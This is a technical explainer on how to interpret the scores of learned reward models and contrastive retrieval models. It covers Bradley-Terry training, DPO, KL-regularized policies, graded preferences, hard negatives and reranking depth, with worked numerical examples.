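# Reward Scores as Classification, Energy or Utility: What a Learned Reward Means and What Optimizing It Does

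## What could the number from a reward model mean?

A reward model is a trained function that takes an input and an output and returns one number. For language models, the input is a prompt, x, and the output is a response, y. The number r(x, y), called the reward score, stands in for a judgment of how good the response is. Developers learn this score from comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* describes the usual method, which is to attach a small linear layer to the end of a language model so that it returns a single number instead of a next word, then train it to score the responses people chose above the ones they rejected. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists language models as a second source of preference data, alongside people.

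The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into four stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on example responses, collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In the last stage, the language model is called the policy, which means a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The model before that stage is called the reference policy.

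The raw scores are hard to interpret. *Why reward models are key for alignment* reports the scores an off-the-shelf reward model gave a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. The unfinished "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377, but the complete question, which ends with "like?", scored only 1.298. Leading companies have much better reward models, but those models' scores have no unit either.

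### Ranking outputs and averaging scores

Developers use the number in two ways, one of which is to rank responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model produces N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Dai and Du (2026) discuss this method at length in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or cubing every score doesn't change which response is returned. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue from this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model meant to pick out good responses has to get the order right but does not need accurate probabilities, which are a further and possibly harder goal.

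The other use is to average the scores. During reinforcement learning, training pushes up the mean score of the policy's responses, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 2, while another gives a response that scores 0 half the time and one that scores 5 the other half. The second policy has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. If the sigmoid function (defined below) is then used to map every score into the range from 0 to 1, the three responses keep their order, but the first policy has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.75.

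An unconstrained optimizer would choose neither policy. It would produce the response scoring 5 every time, on either scale, so the order would again be enough. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse: the language model ends up producing only one response, or a few tied ones. Developers guard against it by penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Training then has to weigh gains in score against distance from the reference policy, so the size of each gain matters, and the order is no longer enough as it was for best-of-N. Many transformations of a reward preserve the ranking, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) begin *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* by asking which of them a policy should maximize.

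Practitioners rarely ask what the number from a reward model means. *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, warns that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are not. It also warns that developers train the reward model to classify preferences correctly, which is a different goal from producing a good policy.

### The basic quantities

A hypothesis about an output is a statement that is true or false, such as "this response is correct" or "this response is the preferred one of the pair". A probability p of 0.99 means that the hypothesis should hold in 99 cases out of 100. The odds are p/(1−p), here 99 to 1, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 4.6. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.01 has log-odds of about −4.6. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits a network whose last layer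 can return any number. Near 0 and 1, a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the probability but about 2.3 to the log-odds, the same increase in log-odds as going from 0.5 to 0.91.

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability, so log-odds of 4.6 become 0.99. Softmax turns the scores of several options into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With two options, softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry model, which uses this form to give the probability that y beats y′ as sigmoid(r(x,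 y) − r(x, y′)).

A sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, but the result is a trustworthy probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that a share p of the cases given probability p turn out true. If a calibrated model gives each of 200 responses a 0.9 chance of being correct, about 180 of them are correct. Calibration is defined for a particular set of cases, so a model can be calibrated on one set and not on another. A model can also be accurate without being calibrated. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It was right 74.2% of the time, but its stated probabilities were far too high for that accuracy.

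An energy is a score that defines a probability distribution once it is exponentiated and normalized. Dai and Du write the probability of y given x as exp(−E(x, y))/Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible outputs for that input. Lower energy means higher probability, so a reward acts as a negative energy. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are energies of −2, −1 and 0, and if those were the only possible outputs, their probabilities would again be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This is the same softmax calculation a classifier uses, but a classifier normalizes over a short list of labels. An energy over responses must be normalized over every text the model could write, and nobody can compute that sum directly. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling all three raises the top output's probability from 0.67 to 0.87.

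A utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that gambles can be ranked by their average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain and values getting wet at 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, and staying dry without one at 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has an expected utility of 5, so the walker should take it. Multiplying all three utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes this ranking. These changes also preserve the relative sizes of the differences between utilities. In an ice cream example from the entry *utility function* on the forum LessWrong, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla, whatever the units.

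The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. If the reference policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. A KL-regularized policy maximizes the expected reward minus beta times this divergence. With beta at 1, the shift from 0.5 to 0.9 increases this objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.37. With beta at 0.1, a rise of 0.04 is enough, so a smaller beta means harder optimization of the reward.

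### Three readings of one score

Researchers interpret r(x, y) as each of these quantities, sometimes using more than one within a few pages. Lambert writes that reward models in RLHF output a probability that a text is of high quality, and later, in a table of model types, lists their output as a quality score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes that the reward equals the probability that a response is acceptable. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) treats a classifier's logits as negative energies. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that each annotator attaches a hidden utility to each response, and derives the comparisons by adding random noise to these utilities.

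| Reading | Claim behind the score | Changes that leave the claim intact | Observation that would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability, often written as log-odds | Among outputs with this score, the hypothesis holds for a share p | None | Raters check many outputs scored at 0.9, and the share that is good is clearly not 90% |
| Energy | For the same input, y is exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) times as probable as y′ | An added constant for each input | In a large sample from the distribution in question, y and y′ occur in some other ratio |
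| Utility | Of two gambles over outputs, the one with the higher average score is better | A positive scale factor and an added constant | The people whose preferences the score represents keep choosing the gamble with the lower average |

The "none" in the first row still allows a change of notation. A probability of 0.5 can be written as log-odds of 0 without changing the claim, but adding 1 to the log-odds turns 0.5 into 0.73, which is a different claim about how often the hypothesis holds. The choice of notation does matter once a policy averages the numbers, and papers that start from a probability choose differently. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* counts an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 as 0.009. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on individual good-or-bad labels learns the log-odds instead. On that scale, the same improvement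 counts as 2.3.

Scores from pairwise comparisons don't fit neatly into any single row. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that one response beats the other, so it specifies an exact probability. A single score, like an energy, includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, because adding the same constant to every response's score leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. Wang and colleagues remove this constant by choosing a reference response for each prompt and calling a response good if it would beat the reference. The response's score minus the reference's score is then the log-odds that the response is good. The sigmoid of that difference is a goodness probability, the probability that an output counts as good under a stated definition.

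An energy can be refuted only if the distribution it describes exists independently of the score. For example, an energy fitted to the behavior of human experts is wrong if the experts do not produce two outputs in the ratio it implies. In KL-regularized training, the exponentiated reward instead helps define the distribution that the policy should move toward. That distribution is a choice, which one can criticize for its results but cannot refute with samples. Korbak and colleagues call exponentiation the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution, but they note that there are others, such as giving zero probability to any text that contains a curse word and leaving the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged.

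Interpreting the score as a utility assumes the most. If the scores of 0, 2 and 5 from the earlier example are utilities, an even chance of getting the worst or the best response is better than getting the middle one for certain. A user who wants dependable medical advice might well prefer the middle response, even if they rank the three exactly as the reward model does. Wang and colleagues state that Bradley-Terry rewards do not automatically correspond to utilities.

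Under any of these readings, the meaning of the score also depends on whose judgments it reflects. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a score that depends on how developers sampled the comparisons, how they modeled the labels and which loss function they minimized, rather than a neutral "human preference". "People prefer this response" is therefore shorthand for a result that depends on those choices, and the meaning of a calibration test depends on which evaluators supplied the labels.

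### Hypotheses about outputs and hypotheses about rewards

The idea that a reward model classifies hypotheses can mean two things. The hypotheses may be about an output, such as whether a response is good, a document matches the query, or an expert produced a move. A reward score then bears on one such hypothesis. They may also be about the reward function itself, such as whether people want brief answers or thorough ones. In that case each hypothesis is a whole scoring rule, and evidence about people's choices shifts probability from one rule to another. Hypotheses of this second kind belong most naturally to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behavior. Lambert describes reward modeling as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning and says they share a high-level problem, but that their methods and aims differ so much that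 researchers often treat them as separate fields.

Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that users want brevity and a 0.3 chance that they want thoroughness, and a long answer would be good with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Its overall chance of being good is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. That chance could also be 0.41 if we were certain what users want and 41% of them liked the answer. An ordinary reward model returns one number per response, which does not distinguish these situations. From here on, we mainly discuss hypotheses about outputs, and consider hypotheses about the reward function where a single score hides the difference.

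The choice among the three readings matters mostly because developers optimize reward scores instead of only looking at them. It affects three practical questions. The first is what a policy optimizes when it maximizes an average of log-odds, and whether anyone wanted that average to be high. The second is how overoptimization arises, where the reward score keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls, and whether a different transformation of the same score would have prevented it. The third is whether a score of 4.6 justifies believing that a response has a 99% chance of being good, or only that it is far ahead of some other response.

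## What does a reward model learn from pairwise preferences?

Because of how developers train a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability, but a single score does not.

### Classifying pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the response the annotator chose. The task is to classify the pair as "first is preferred" or "second is preferred". Logistic regression computes a number from each example, treats it as the log-odds of the first class, and adjusts its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Bradley-Terry training does the same, except that the number must be a difference between two scores, d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The predicted probability of "first is preferred" is therefore sigmoid(d). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes reward-model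 training as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss for one comparison is −log sigmoid(winner's score − loser's score). It is 0.13 when the winner is ahead by 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the winner is behind by 2. If p is the probability the model assigned to the observed choice, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Each training step therefore raises the winner's relative score a lot when the model had scored the loser much higher, and very little when it had already scored the winner much higher.

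Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer y₁. With a score gap of d, the average loss is −0.8 log sigmoid(d) − 0.2 log(1 − sigmoid(d)), and its derivative is sigmoid(d) − 0.8. The loss is lowest when d = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, the log-odds of the annotators' preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, that the function with the lowest expected loss returns the preference log-odds for every pair. If all 100 annotators prefer y₁, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training can widen it indefinitely. This becomes a problem once a policy optimizes the score.

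Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x does not change the loss, because the constant cancels in the gap between two scores: [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine C(x), so a single score can be read as a probability only relative to a reference response.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the optimal KL-regularized policy, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. But because the constant can differ between prompts, we can't compare scores across prompts. If a poem scores 3 and a proof written for another prompt scores 2, we can't conclude that the poem is the better response.

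### Labels for single responses

Annotators could instead label each response good or bad. Each score is then the log-odds that the response is labeled good, with no free constant, because shifting the scores would change the predicted label probabilities. Some methods train a language model directly on such labels. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) covers one of them, Kahneman-Tversky optimization.

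Under one condition, training on pairs and training a classifier give the same score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which the winners come from one distribution, p₊(y|x), and the losers come independently from another, p₋(y|x). The Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, with r(x, y) = log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that separates winners from losers in an equal mixture learns the same quantity. Developers can create such data by using a good generator for the winners and a bad one for the losers.

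In ordinary annotation, by contrast, the annotator sees two responses and picks one, so if the loser is strong, the winner is probably stronger. A classifier trained to predict "won" or "lost" for each response separately learns what Sun and colleagues describe as the log-odds of winning a randomized comparison, which depends on the opponents. Suppose half the opponents have a Bradley-Terry score of 3 and half have −3. Responses with scores of 0, 2 and 5 would win 50%, 63% and 94% of their comparisons, so the classifier would score them 0, 0.54 and 2.76. This keeps the order but shrinks the gaps between scores from 2 and 3 to 0.54 and 2.22.

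### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues accept distorted gaps between rewards as long as the order is right, which they call order consistency. They assume that annotators pick the truly better response more reliably when the true gap is larger. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to learn the order from such labels. Their alternative is to split each comparison into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, train any off-the-shelf classifier, and use its logit as the reward.

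They also prove that, under demanding conditions, a model whose ordering matches the annotations will mostly match the true ordering. With the two error parameters in their result set to 0.05 and 0.1, the model must agree with at least 99.5% of annotations, and annotators must be right about 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Even then, the guaranteed agreement with the true ordering is at most 70%. The labels in their experiments are too noisy for any model to agree with 99.5% of them, so for realistic data the argument depends on the experiments.

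More than 12,000 runs covered six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example responses) and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models, called "golden" and treated as the truth, stood in for human annotators. Added noise made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong, and the number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. The reward models trained on these labels were a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, a similar network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. Each was judged by how much the golden score improved when it picked the best of 500 responses.

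The classifiers generally did better and lost less performance as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that a classifier can be practical for selecting responses. But best-of-500 selection doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so it can't show whether distorting them does harm. This test was chosen partly because fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning for every setup would have taken too much compute.

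In another set of runs, the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts. These comparisons reduce the constants C(x) to one constant for the whole dataset. Training on them produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. However, the simulated annotators relied on a golden reward model, which scores every response on one scale. It's less clear that people could judge whether a sonnet answers its prompt better than a tax explanation answers another.

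A KL-regularized policy does use the gaps, so the argument for order alone doesn't extend to it. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard formula for the optimal policy:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the three responses above, with beta at 1 and equal probabilities under the reference policy. The Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 2 and 5 give them probabilities of 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946. The classifier's scores of 0, 0.54 and 2.76 give 0.05, 0.09 and 0.85. Changing beta can't reconcile the two policies, because it rescales both gaps by the same factor and the classifier shrank one of them much more than the other.

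Even without a KL penalty, the order can be insufficient if an action's outcome is uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The order of the outcomes is always win, safe, loss. But the gamble is better only if the win is worth more than 10, and we can't tell that from the order.

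Even undistorted Bradley-Terry score gaps may be the wrong ones to optimize, because they measure how reliably people prefer one response to another, which may differ from how much better it is.

### The policy as its own classifier

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward:

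r(x, y) = beta log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + beta log Z(x).

Z(x) takes too much computation to estimate in practice, but the term containing it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it is another constant C(x) and cancels when we subtract two rewards. This leaves a Bradley-Terry classifier whose score is beta log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. DPO applies the usual logistic loss to the difference between the winner's and the loser's scores, and adjusts the language model itself to reduce that loss. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single prompts.

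Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy should predict that the winner is preferred 88% of the time. This requires a score gap of 2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 20. Relative to the reference policy, the odds of writing the winner instead of the loser must grow by a factor of about 485 million. Over 200 words, a change of about 10% per word is enough to produce this factor, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words.

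DPO scores do have a fixed zero. A score of 0 means that the policy gives the response the same probability as the reference policy does, which doesn't indicate the response's quality. Wills and colleagues point out that the winner can have the higher score even when the policy is more likely to write the loser. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.01 and the loser 0.20, and training changes these to 0.008 and 0.05. The winner now has the higher DPO score because its probability fell by a smaller factor. But the policy has become less likely to write the winner, and still writes the loser about six times as often.

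### When no single score fits

In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero for any three responses A, B and C, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Real preferences may not satisfy this constraint.

Preferences can violate it by forming a cycle, even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If all pairs appear equally often in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, although 67% of the annotators prefer the same response in each pair.

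Preferences can also violate the relation without forming a cycle. Suppose half the annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half choose at random. In the pooled data, 69% of choices favor A over B and 69% favor B over C. Under Bradley-Terry, those two percentages imply that 83% favor A over C, but only 74% do. No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, even though every annotator either favors the order A, B, C or has no preference.

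Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network doesn't solve this problem. If the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the model's scores are bounded, the excess loss can't fall below a floor proportional to the average squared violation of the relation. Pukdee and colleagues show that training in such cases finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the cycle above, if most of the comparisons were between A and B, A would score higher than B only because of which pairs the developers collected.

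Even when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, we can't tell from the scores why annotators disagree. If 73% of labels favor y₁, each annotator might choose it 73% of the time, or 73% of annotators might always choose it. Sun and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry from the second explanation. They assume that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains Bradley-Terry in a similar way, as a special case of a model that gives each response a distribution over scores. Raheja and Pochhi report a finding by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of annotator in a population requires rankings of at least three responses, because pairwise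 choices alone are not enough.

### Which question did the annotator answer?

Developers who use the Bradley-Terry model assume that annotators compared the quantity the developers wanted to learn. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption in 2022 for agents that act over many steps, where annotators compare short segments of behavior. Researchers had usually assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the segment with less regret, which is the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible.

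The two models can rank the same two segments in opposite orders. In one segment, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so partial return ranks the first segment higher. Regret ranks the second higher, as most people probably would.

In the experiment, participants learned a game about driving a delivery van around a grid, including the dollar value of each outcome. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Both models were tested on preferences held out from fitting. The average logistic loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of 54% and the regret model 57%, compared with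 50% for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. With small training sets, the rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often.

The constant from the Bradley-Terry derivation can change the optimal policy in this setting. If an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. If we add 2 points to every step, it gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal forever. Under the partial-return model, we cannot distinguish these two reward functions by comparing segments of equal length.

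The two models make identical predictions about two complete responses to the same prompt, because both responses start from the same point and nothing happens after they end. The predictions could differ again in a long conversation or an agent's task, where a good decision can still turn out badly.

### Grades of preference

Many annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response, with grades such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers have often handled these grades by rule of thumb. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, merged the top two and discarded the other two. For Llama 2, the developers had tried subtracting a fixed margin for each grade from the score gap in the loss, with larger margins for stronger preferences.

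Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades numerically in the annotators' instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the response, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.1, and a tie would mean 50%. The gap would still be a log-odds, but only if annotators estimate other people's opinions correctly on average.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn from the data how large a score gap each grade represents. Their model places thresholds along the range of possible gaps, and the probability that an annotator gives at least a certain grade is sigmoid(gap − threshold). Suppose, for example, that the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for "worse". A gap of 2 then implies an 82% chance of at least "slightly better", 62% of at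 least "better" and 27% of "significantly better". Because the model subtracts a threshold, the gap alone is no longer the log-odds that the annotator prefers the response. The constant C(x) still cancels, so a single score still has no meaning on its own.

The thresholds also don't fully determine the scale of the scores. If the model puts every training pair in the right grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always reduces the loss. The training objective therefore includes a penalty on large thresholds, and the size of the gaps depends partly on the penalty's strength.

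They trained three language models on each of two datasets and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of these 12 combinations, so its advantage over the rules of thumb is real but uneven. On one benchmark, using Llama 3.1 8B, it ordered 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry, and the average score gap on those pairs was 0.5 instead of 3.8. Shrinking every score would also reduce the gap, so the smaller gap alone doesn't establish that the probabilities are better calibrated. On 448 held-out comparisons, which provide more direct evidence, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. When they instead fitted thresholds to already trained reward models, the best results were 16% and 49%.

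## What do the scores of a contrastive retrieval model measure?

Developers often train a search system's scoring model by contrastive learning. The model receives a query, one document known to match it, and one or more other documents, called negatives, and has to pick out the match. With one negative, this is the same pairwise classification as in preference learning, except that "matches the query" replaces "is preferred". With more negatives, the model chooses among K hypotheses, one for each candidate document, such as "document 1 is the match".

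The standard loss for this task is InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced it to learn useful features from unlabeled speech, images and text. The model gives each of the K candidates a score s(q, d), softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative log probability of the true match. When K is 2, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

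### The optimal score

Let p(d|q) be the probability that document d is the match for query q, and p_neg(d) the probability of drawing d as a negative. If candidate i is the match, the probability of drawing this particular set of candidates is p(dᵢ|q) multiplied by p_neg(dⱼ) for every other candidate j. Each position is equally likely to hold the match, so Bayes' rule gives hypothesis i a probability proportional to that product. Dividing all K products by p_neg(d₁) × … × p_neg(d_K) leaves

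P(i is the match) = [p(dᵢ|q)/p_neg(dᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(dⱼ|q)/p_neg(dⱼ)].

Softmax produces exactly these probabilities if the score is

s(q, d) = log[p(d|q)/p_neg(d)] + C(q),

where C(q) is any constant that is the same for all documents scored against q. As van den Oord and colleagues point out, the optimal score doesn't depend on the number of negatives. For K = 2, it is the log-ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived for winners and losers drawn from two separate distributions.

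Developers usually take the negatives from the same training batch, so each query's negatives are the documents that match the other queries. A document then appears as a negative about as often as it appears as a match, and p_neg(d) is its overall frequency p(d). In that case log[p(d|q)/p(d)] is the pointwise mutual information between the query and the document. It is positive if the document matches this query more often than queries in general, and negative if less often.

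The average of this quantity over matching pairs is the mutual information, which measures how much the query reveals about the document. Many researchers have used the InfoNCE loss to estimate it, because log K minus the average loss is a lower bound on it, but the bound can be loose. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the true value is 2 bits for every query, the bound can't exceed 1.19 bits with 4 candidates or 1.93 bits with 64, however good the model is.

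### A rare document can outrank a likelier one

Suppose document 1 has probability 0.10 of being the match for a query and an overall frequency of 0.05. Document 2 has probability 0.02 of being the match and an overall frequency of 0.0001.

| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the match | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Overall frequency | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Ratio | 2 | 200 |
| Score (log of the ratio) | 0.69 | 5.30 |
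| Log of the overall frequency | −3.00 | −9.21 |
| Sum of the last two rows | −2.30 | −3.91 |

Document 2 scores well above document 1, although document 1 is five times as likely to be the match. This isn't a training error, because when the only candidates are these two documents, one the match and the other a random negative, document 2 is the match 99% of the time. That is because document 1 is a common negative and document 2 almost never appears as one. But the 99% figure doesn't apply to someone searching the whole collection, whose candidates aren't a match paired with a random negative.

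Adding the log of the overall frequency to each score corrects the ranking. The sums are log 0.10 and log 0.02, which differ by log 5, or 1.61. Exponentiating each sum gives the overall frequency times the exponentiated score. The optimal KL-regularized policy has the same form when beta is 1 and the overall frequencies are the reference policy. This is why using pointwise mutual information as a reward makes the policy update Bayesian.

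The scores need no correction if developers draw negatives uniformly from the collection, because p_neg(d) is then the same for every document and becomes part of the constant. Even with non-uniform negatives, someone looking for a document specifically about their query, rather than one that suits many queries, might prefer the uncorrected order.

### Harder negatives change the meaning of the score

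Random negatives soon become too easy, so developers often add hard negatives, documents that resemble the query but aren't labeled as matches. The probability of drawing a negative then depends on the query. Suppose a sampler draws document 1 for our query with probability 0.05, as before, but draws document 2 with probability 0.04 because it resembles the query. The ratios become 2 and 0.5, so document 1 now ranks first even though neither document's relevance has changed.

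A model trained this way learns scores that measure how much more likely a document is to be the match than to be drawn by the sampler as a negative. If the sampler drew each document in proportion to its true chance of being the match, the optimal scores would all be equal. Adding the log of the sampler's probability to each score would restore the correct ranking, but only for documents the sampler can draw. If the sampler takes negatives only from the top 100 search results, training provides almost no evidence about how to score irrelevant documents outside those results.

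The choice of negatives also affects which features a model learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained models to recognize which snippet of audio came next in a recording, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the models' features. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. A likely reason is that a model can rule out many mixed-speaker negatives by voice alone, without learning much about what the person is saying.

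### No way to reject every candidate

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the candidates, so they depend on which candidates are present. Document 2 has a 99% probability against document 1 alone, but 50% against 99 documents with the same score as document 1. Both probabilities are correct if each set of candidates contains exactly one match.

In a real search, there may be no match. Take two irrelevant documents with ratios of 0.01 and 0.001, meaning they match this query far less often than they match others. Softmax gives the first a probability of 91%. We can't detect the problem from the raw scores either, because the constant C(q) could raise both to any level.

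Ryu and colleagues solve this by adding an "anchor" class, meaning "none of the candidates is the match", and including some sets of only negatives in training. The probability of the new class is ν/(ν + the sum of the ratios), where ν sets how common such sets are. With two candidates and ν at 1, a third of the sets contain no match. The probability of "none" is then 98.9% for the two irrelevant documents and 0.5% for the original pair. The anchor also forces C(q) to be zero, just as good-or-bad labels remove the constant from a reward model's scores. In their experiments, it gave much better estimates of mutual information but didn't improve the features for other tasks, so the missing constant matters mainly when someone wants to interpret a single score.

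Another solution is to judge each document separately, as relevant or not. The optimal logit is the log-ratio plus the log-odds that a training pair is a match, so it has a fixed zero, but the resulting probability is calibrated only for the training mix. If 1 in 10 training pairs is a match, a document with a ratio of 200 gets a probability of 96%. In a pool where only 1 in 1,000 documents is relevant, the correct probability for the same ratio is 17%.

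Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, tested two commercial services that return a separate relevance probability for each document. For each of 300 scientific claims, an embedding model selected 50 candidates from 5,183 documents, and each service then reordered them. Reordering raised nDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the top ten results with a maximum of 1, from 0.64 to 0.75 with one service and to 0.78 with the other. This is good evidence about ranking, but they didn't test whether the probabilities were calibrated.

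Letting a model reason before it judges can make its probabilities worse. *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* reports that when models judged documents one at a time, reasoning biased them toward answering "relevant". They identified more of the relevant documents but also accepted more irrelevant ones, which harmed the ranking when most candidates were irrelevant.

### What happens when a reranker scores more documents

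Many search systems work in two stages. A fast model called a retriever selects candidates from the whole collection, and a slower model called a reranker reads each one together with the query and reorders the candidates. If the reranker scores relevance more accurately than the retriever, giving it more candidates should improve the results, because a larger set contains more relevant documents.

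Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Drowning in Documents* with three retrievers, four rerankers and eight datasets, five academic and three from businesses. They couldn't use one reranker on the business data for legal reasons, which left 87 combinations of retriever, reranker and dataset. They increased the number of reranked documents to more than 5,000, where earlier studies had typically stopped at 100 or 1,000, and measured the share of relevant documents that reached the top ten.

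| Result | Academic data (60 combinations) | Business data (27 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking beat the retriever alone at some depth | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It did so, and never fell below the retriever at any depth | 23.3% | 22.2% |
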